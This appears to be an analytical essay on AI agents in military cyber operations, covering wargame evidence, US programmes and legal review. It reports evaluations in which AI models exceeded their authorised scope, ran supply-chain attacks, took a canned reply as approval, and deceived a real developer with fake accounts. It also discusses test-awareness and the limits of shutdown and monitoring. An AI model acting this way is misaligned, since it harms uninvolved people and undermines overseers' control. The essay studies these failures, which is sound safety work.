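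Doubt about their own nuclear weapons made the teams more cautious. Among players whose state had the weakness but no exploit, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness had led to nuclear restraint. Some explained that they weren't sure their weapons would work. This resembles self-uncertainty, but the players doubted nuclear weapons that an enemy might have disabled, rather than a cyber capability that nobody had measured.

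Teams with an exploit were bolder. Of those with an exploit and no weakness, 45 per cent used the exploit in the first crisis and 82 per cent in the second. Teams that also had a weakness used it about half as often in the first crisis, but 92 per cent did so in the second. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second crisis anyway. No team without an exploit chose to use nuclear weapons, but in the second crisis 21 per cent of teams with only an exploit did, as did 11 per cent of those with both. If the groups were about equal in size, that is only about six and three teams respectively.

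Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in cyber exploits is more dangerous than uncertainty. The evidence for overconfidence is strongest for the teams that invented an exploit, since nobody had told them it would work. Teams that received one had been told it had a high probability of success, so using it wasn't necessarily overconfident. The researchers reply that players took the same wording less seriously when it described their own side's weakness.

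The game provides less evidence about trials. Every exploit came with the same description, so the researchers couldn't compare confident owners with doubtful ones. Teams also received no results from one crisis to the next and couldn't try the exploit on something smaller, so they had nothing to gain from an experiment. Their reasons for holding back included fear of nuclear retaliation and a wish to keep the exploit for later. The second reason is at least as consistent with trusting the exploit as with doubting it.

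### The record of restraint

States have used cyber operations for spying far more often than for destruction. Schneider and colleagues' review of case studies, experiments and wargames found little or no evidence that cyber operations made crises more violent. Some scholars attribute this restraint to uncertainty.

Two American decisions show how hard it is to separate uncertainty from other reasons for restraint. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the United States had planned to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by cyberattack before invading Iraq in 2003. Officials never approved the plan because they feared that the damage would spread through the international banking system. Doubt about the attack's wider effects held them back, rather than doubt that it would work. In 2011, according to the same newspaper, the Obama administration considered a cyberattack on Libya's air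 defences but decided against it. Officials worried about setting a precedent for other countries and about whether the president needed to inform Congress, and they had little time to prepare. The United States then used conventional weapons, which it knew would work.

States may also hold back for reasons unrelated to doubt about their capability. An agency may prefer to keep spying on a network rather than reveal its presence by causing damage. Governments may fear retaliation, or find that sanctions or missiles serve them better. The short life of cyber weapons, which Smeets describes, may be another reason. The record is also incomplete, because outsiders can't distinguish a failed attack that nobody noticed from restraint.

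One finding counts against doubt as the main explanation for restraint. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments and content analysis in which people tended to overestimate cyber capabilities and underestimate vulnerabilities. If leaders do the same, they may hold back despite their confidence. The certainty trough would also limit how much doubt restrains use, since the engineers who doubt a system don't decide whether to use it.

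The cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid may have served as trials. A year after the 2015 attack, a second one used more automated software and cut electricity to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Some security analysts concluded that Russia was using Ukraine as a testing ground for attacks it might later carry out elsewhere. But Russia was already fighting Ukraine and had reason to attack its grid even if it didn't want to learn anything.

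### Trials under way in the United States

The clearest current example is the NSA's experimental use of Mythos to judge how well the model finds weaknesses in rivals' networks, which The New York Times reported in August 2026. The risk depends on the method. Officials could have the model study copies of software that rivals use, which nobody abroad would notice, or let it probe the networks themselves. The account Defense One relays doesn't specify how the NSA is doing it. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said people would always check whether its use of AI complied with the law, but a lawful trial can still alarm its target.

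Cyber Command's funding requests for AI have grown quickly. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, reports that it requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" project for fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) lists offensive operations, defence and intelligence among the areas that the money should improve. Both figures are only requests, and DefenseScoop reports that part of the original project's funding was existing money that the command had moved from its operations budget to research.

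The project tries out AI tools in 90-day cycles, according to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget*. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command is piloting commercial systems on infrastructure that lets operators switch between models, possibly including foreign ones. Switching would help the command tell whether a failure came from one model or from something all the models share. But a command official told Matishak that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing". Teams working separately may repeat one another's failures if they don't share results.

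General Rudd has also set up a task force across the NSA and Cyber Command to work out how to run companies' models safely on the most highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report, attributes the task force to the arrival of models that find flaws faster than the best human hackers. That suggests officials were responding more to evidence that the models are capable than to doubt about what they can do. Running the models on those networks could still reduce doubt later, because testers could use them with secret intelligence about targets.

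The Army's plans go further. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises documents The Intercept obtained about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army wants agents that can move through an adversary's network, find a target, disable or delete it and then erase themselves, with little human oversight. They would also copy themselves to other devices. A document for contractors describes the purpose as mainly offensive. In July 2026 the Army publicly asked companies for proposals, and Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* says it held an online event in October to assess them. It is not publicly known whether anyone has built a working tool.

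An agent like this would be hard to learn from. The Army wants it to send back as little as possible, avoid detection and destroy itself afterwards. If Arland used one against the port and nothing happened, the command might not know whether the agent had failed to get in, picked the wrong machine or erased itself too early. Arland would have paid for a trial and risked exposure while learning little more than that the port was still open. It could run trials with a version that reports more, but that version would be easier to detect, so Arland would learn less about how well the original hides.

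Senior officials have encouraged experiments more generally. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for experimentation and promised an "AI-first" force when he launched the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026. One of the strategy's seven main projects is to develop and test agents for planning and fighting battles. In October, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued that fear shouldn't stop the Army from fully embracing the technology, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He reasoned that hostile users would adopt it whatever the United States did.

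These programmes show that the United States is trying out AI for cyber operations, but not that doubt about its capability caused the trials. Even a government confident in its AI would run pilots before buying it in quantity. Competition with China or a general preference for offence would also explain the trials. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, reported that officials had previewed a strategy emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

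Showing that doubt was the cause would require more specific evidence, such as records of officials writing down an estimate before a trial, choosing a target because it would settle a disagreement, or cancelling an operation after a poor result. Any such records are probably secret. The public evidence also comes almost entirely from one country, which discusses its military budgets more openly than its rivals do.

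### When a target mistakes a trial for an attack

If the neighbour finds Arland's agent on its railway server, it can't easily tell a trial from the start of an attack.

The neighbour's conclusion should depend partly on how often Arland runs trials. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Arland is preparing a real attack this month, and that it would have an 80 per cent chance of finding an agent if Arland were. If trials are rare, and it would find an agent in only 2 per cent of months when no attack is being prepared, finding one raises the estimated chance of a real attack to 68 per cent. If trials are common, and it would find an agent in 20 per cent of those months, finding one raises the estimate to only 17 per cent. Frequent trials therefore make each discovery less alarming, but they also make it easier for the neighbour to dismiss real preparations.

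In a crisis the neighbour starts out more suspicious. If it already put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, finding an agent would raise this to 63 per cent even where trials were common. A crisis is also when Arland's minister most wants to know whether the operation would work, so she is likely to be tempted to run the trial at the worst time. She would do better to run it in a quiet period, although some of what she learned would be out of date by the time she needed it.

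Chinese officials already interpret American access to their networks as preparation for attack. In August 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, accused the NSA of planting the means to disrupt China's National Time Service Center in preparation for large-scale destructive operations. *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’*, an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports the accusation, which serves a diplomatic purpose. It also quotes a Chinese academic who warned against treating the NSA's reorganisation as evidence that any particular attack had begun. Neither was discussing AI trials, but Lin's statement suggests how Beijing might describe a trial it discovered.

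Arland may not expect this reaction. Many players in Schneider and colleagues' wargame regarded the cyber exploit as less escalatory than other options, partly because it was covert. That reasoning holds only while the exploit stays covert. A trial that uses AI agents could also grow without anyone ordering it to, as OpenAI's evaluation did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A neighbour that found copies of an agent on fifty machines would have little reason to believe that Arland had meant to test it on one.

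Schneider (2026) argues that complex networks that entangle nuclear and other systems raise the risk of accidental or inadvertent nuclear use. An agent that Arland sent to study an ordinary military network could accidentally enter one that also carried nuclear orders, and Arland's operators might not know.

In the wargame, some teams that learned of a weakness in their nuclear command system gave launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or planned to automate launches. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. If a real state had given that order, a commander who mistook a trial for such an attack could start a nuclear war.

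## Deciding whether to use an AI system in an operation

Suppose Arland has finished its trials, and its commander asks the minister to approve the attack on the railway. The minister will want to know whether the attack would work. She also has to ask whether the neighbour would notice, how far the effects might spread, what intelligence Arland would lose if the neighbour found its access, and what Arland would do if the agent failed.

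### What a commander has to estimate

A capability test helps with some of these questions much more than others.

| Estimate | What a capability test adds | What else the commander needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | The agent's skill at the steps tested | Access to the railway, and knowledge of what the server controls |
| Chance of detection | Little, unless people defend the range | The railway's monitoring software and staffing |
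| Spread of effects | Whether the agent left its assigned target in the test | A map of what else depends on the server |
| Intelligence lost | Almost nothing | What Arland learns from its access, and whether it has another source |
| Fallback | How often the agent gets stuck | Whether people can take over, and who is relying on the attack |

In the earlier example, the minister needed a 50 per cent chance of success because success was worth 10, a visible failure meant a loss of 4 and acting carried an expected loss of 3. Suppose the expected loss of 3 comes from a 50 per cent chance that the attack exposes access worth 4 to Arland's intelligence service and a 5 per cent chance that it spreads and does damage worth 20. If engineers then learn that the server also runs the tunnel ventilation and raise their estimate of the second risk to 20 per cent, the expected loss from acting doubles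 to 6. The minister now needs a 71 per cent chance of success, although the agent has not changed.

American planners use the term "intelligence gain/loss" for weighing an attack against the spying it might end. General Rudd has to consider both interests because he heads the agency that would lose the intelligence and the command that would carry out the attack.

A fallback can make a weak agent good enough to use. If the agent has a 40 per cent chance of success and Arland's operators could take over and rescue a quarter of its failures, the overall chance of success rises to 55 per cent. But if troops are due to cross the border once the trains stop, the consequences of failure are far worse than embarrassment, and the commander needs a plan for calling the troops back.

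### A hard test without defenders

AISI's most difficult published range, Zero Energy, shows how uneven this information can be. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research and, unlike The Last Ones, has strong security controls and no planted attack route. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

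Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That is strong evidence of skill on this cyber range, though a setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to make inaccessible.

The result provides much less evidence about detection. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team and nobody to respond to an incident (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

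The length of each run gives some indication of how likely an agent is to be noticed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6. If the railway's staff had a 5 per cent chance of noticing the agent each hour, the faster model would finish unnoticed about 45 per cent of the time and the slower one about 11 per cent. A commander could therefore face very different odds of detection with two agents that both had perfect scores.

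### Whether the agent will do only its task

Even an agent that can certainly stop the trains may take unsanctioned actions along the way. AISI examined this in September 2026, in pre-release tests of Astra. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which a model faced a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be open by accident. They ran each scenario five times. Another AI model simulated the output of every command, so no command reached a real system.

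The instructions listed the networks that the model was allowed to attack, but GPT-6 Astra often launched supply-chain attacks without being asked, attacking outside software projects to reach its target through them. It got as far as trying to deliver malicious code, the last stage, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

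Clearer orders made Astra much less likely to exceed its scope. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which it had done so most often and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49, which is still about 8 per cent. If Arland ran ten operations at that rate, there would be a 57 per cent chance of at least one agent carrying out such an attack.

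Astra also sent a request for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs on those ten scenarios. The software always replied with a standard message to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this as approval. A request for permission is a useful safeguard only if a person reads it and can refuse.

AISI designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so 29.2 per cent isn't a rate for hacking work in general. The test covered only one kind of misconduct. Some runs ended before the model could get further, so the figure is a lower bound for these scenarios. Astra also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated and sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking. It might be more careful with real people, but it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

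AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, and they would probably have stopped much of this. That is some reassurance for most users, but a cyber command would probably run the model without the filters because they would block its own operation too.

OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, citing a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The two findings are compatible, because a model may behave well in everyday programming but badly when it has run out of permitted ways to break into a system. The second situation is much closer to a military operation.

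### The incident behind the simulation

AISI built these scenarios after something similar happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on two ranges, and in one of the 122 runs Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project and used fake accounts to press that person to accept it. AISI had listed the networks the agents could attack and given them internet access to download tools, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use that access.

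Vague instructions explain only part of what Mythos 5 did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation and edited the summary from which the model resumed its work. With 16 edits showing that the target was real and unrelated to the test, Mythos 5 mostly agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run when left to continue the task. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

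Arland's commander might therefore ask the agent whether the ambulance service is off limits, be told correctly that it is, and still see the agent attack it. The researchers suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks is part of the cause, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to confirm this.

More capable models don't always behave worse. In a wider comparison of eight models, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to identify the scenario as a possible test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would hold outside one.

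### NotPetya

An operation can also work as designed and still cause damage far beyond its apparent target. On 27 June 2017, hackers released the NotPetya malware through an update to M.E.Doc, a tax program that many businesses in Ukraine used. It spread across each network using stolen passwords and exploits for Windows flaws that Microsoft had already patched. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying would not have recovered the data.

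Many foreign companies had an office in Ukraine that ran M.E.Doc and shared a network with the rest of the firm. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. A White House estimate put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. It is still unclear whether the attackers wanted to punish firms that did business in Ukraine or didn't care where the program went.

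NotPetya would have scored highly on a capability test because it spread quickly and destroyed what it reached. To foresee the damage, its developers would have needed to know who used M.E.Doc and which networks those users shared. They could also have limited the damage by restricting the destructive part to particular equipment, as Stuxnet's developers did.

Unlike NotPetya, which copied itself wherever it could, an AI agent can read instructions about where to stop, which could make it safer. But an agent can also find a way out that its operators didn't know about, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Arland's commander therefore needs both a map of the railway's connections and some evidence that the agent will stay within the limits it is given.

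### What the law requires a state to know

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish its conclusion. The United States has not ratified it but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

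The reviewers must consider the rule of distinction, which allows attackers to aim only at military objectives. The rule also forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a particular military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Proportionality applies to each attack and forbids it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

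Arland's lawyers would therefore want to know whether the railway carries troops, who else depends on it and what would happen to passengers when the signals failed. A score of 30 per cent on the practice network would not help them answer these questions, though it would help a little in estimating the expected advantage, which is lower if the attack will probably fail.

An agent's tendency to stray is harder to fit into these rules. A lawyer might compare it to a missile that misses 8 per cent of the time, which isn't unlawful for that reason alone. The comparison seems weak to me because a stray missile falls at random, whereas Mythos 5 picked a civilian and tried to deceive them. But the 8 per cent comes from scenarios chosen to be difficult, and a legal reviewer considers a weapon's normal use.

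No court has ruled on such a case.

States also disagree about which cyber operations these rules cover. The rules on distinction and proportionality apply mainly to "attacks" in an armed conflict. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by a group of international lawyers, defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the group would count a loss of function as damage if restoring it required replacing physical parts. For the International Committee of the Red Cross, disabling an object can be enough. Israel said in 2020 that an attack requires expected physical damage. If Arland froze the railway's signalling software for a day and nobody was hurt, the operation would be an attack under the Red Cross's view, but perhaps not under Israel's.

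Lawyers also disagree about data. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* group thought that data was not an "object" that the law protects, so the law would not prohibit deleting civilian records unless the deletion caused other harm. The Red Cross disputes this. Lawyers also haven't settled which cyber tools count as weapons. They don't usually treat a program that only copies files as a weapon, but the same AI agent can copy files in one operation and disable equipment in the next.

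Governments can set their own limits, though these raise the same factual questions. Just Security describes an American presidential memorandum of August 2026 that lets approved companies, under government control, carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. It prohibits operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to reach the legal threshold for a use of force. An official can't judge whether an operation is likely to do either without estimating how far its effects would spread.

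### Task Force Lexington

The US Army offers the best-documented example of a command deciding how much to let its AI agents do. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026. About ten people develop the agents, build their scaffolds and train them, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). Each agent learns a particular job, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst.

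The agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated practice environment. People check the work and retrain them, then gradually let them operate on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. By October the task force had planned an entire defensive team of agents. MeriTalk reports that the agents have defensive and offensive roles, but a person still oversees all their work. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the staff decide daily and weekly what an agent can do alone and what a person should still check.

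Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" (DefenseScoop, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the command hasn't published how many tasks the agents completed, how hard the tasks were or what would count as straying. Most of the publicly described work is on the Army's own network, where a mistake is easier to notice and undo than on a foreign one.

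AISI's results for Astra and Mythos 5 don't transfer directly to these agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents* reports that the command chose not to use the leading commercial models, partly because of token costs. Its agents may be less inclined to stray or less able to.

### Approving an agent in stages

Arland could copy this method. Its agent might begin on the practice network, move to Arland's own railway with a person approving each step, then spy on a foreign network, and only later disrupt one. The command would gain evidence at each stage before it risked more, and a person could correct mistakes before they did much harm.

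Good conduct on easy tasks may not predict conduct on hard ones. Suppose Arland's agent strays in 8 per cent of hard tasks and never in easy ones, and that 2 per cent of its early tasks are hard. It would have a 62 per cent chance of completing 300 early tasks without straying. If it did, the command would conclude that the agent strays in less than 1 per cent of tasks, then send it against the railway, a hard task in which it has an 8 per cent chance of straying.

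A sandbox can also make an agent look more obedient than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues examined why models stopped before completing an attack. Sol and Astra mostly reasoned that continuing would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's record looks perfect because it never tried to deliver malicious code, but it might have done worse if the obstacles had been smaller. Commanders who relax an agent's restrictions because of its clean record may remove the obstacles that prevented misconduct in testing.

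Arland can partly answer this objection by making the early stages harder. It can give the agent tasks with no permitted solution, leave tempting routes open on the practice network and read the records to see why the agent stopped. An agent that recognises the test may still behave better than it would in the field.

The command can also rely less on the agent's judgement. It could send all the agent's traffic through a gateway that allows only listed addresses, which would keep the agent away from software projects on the public internet. The gateway wouldn't stop the agent from moving from the railway's server to a hospital on the same internal network. Just Security recommends that the American programme require live monitoring, a way to shut agents down and logs that nobody can alter. These would help Arland too, although a shutdown order wouldn't reach an agent that had lost contact,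 and it wouldn't undo damage already done.

Human approval works best for a few important decisions, such as whether the agent may enter a new network or disable equipment. Nobody can give careful thought to every command in a 15-hour run, and pausing for approval each time would give the night shift more time to notice the intrusion.

An update may also make a system behave very differently. The fall from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 was an improvement, at least in the test, but another update could make the result worse. Retraining changes an agent too, so when Task Force Lexington retrains one to correct a mistake, some of its earlier evidence about that agent may no longer apply. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons says that a state should review a weapon again after modifying it, but doesn't say how large a change to an AI model would require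 a new review.

Repeating the tests need not cost much in computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000, and Arland could run many at once. Reading the records would take people far longer than running the tests. If the supplier of a hosted model replaced it a week before the operation, the commander would have to tell the minister that most of the evidence concerned a different agent.
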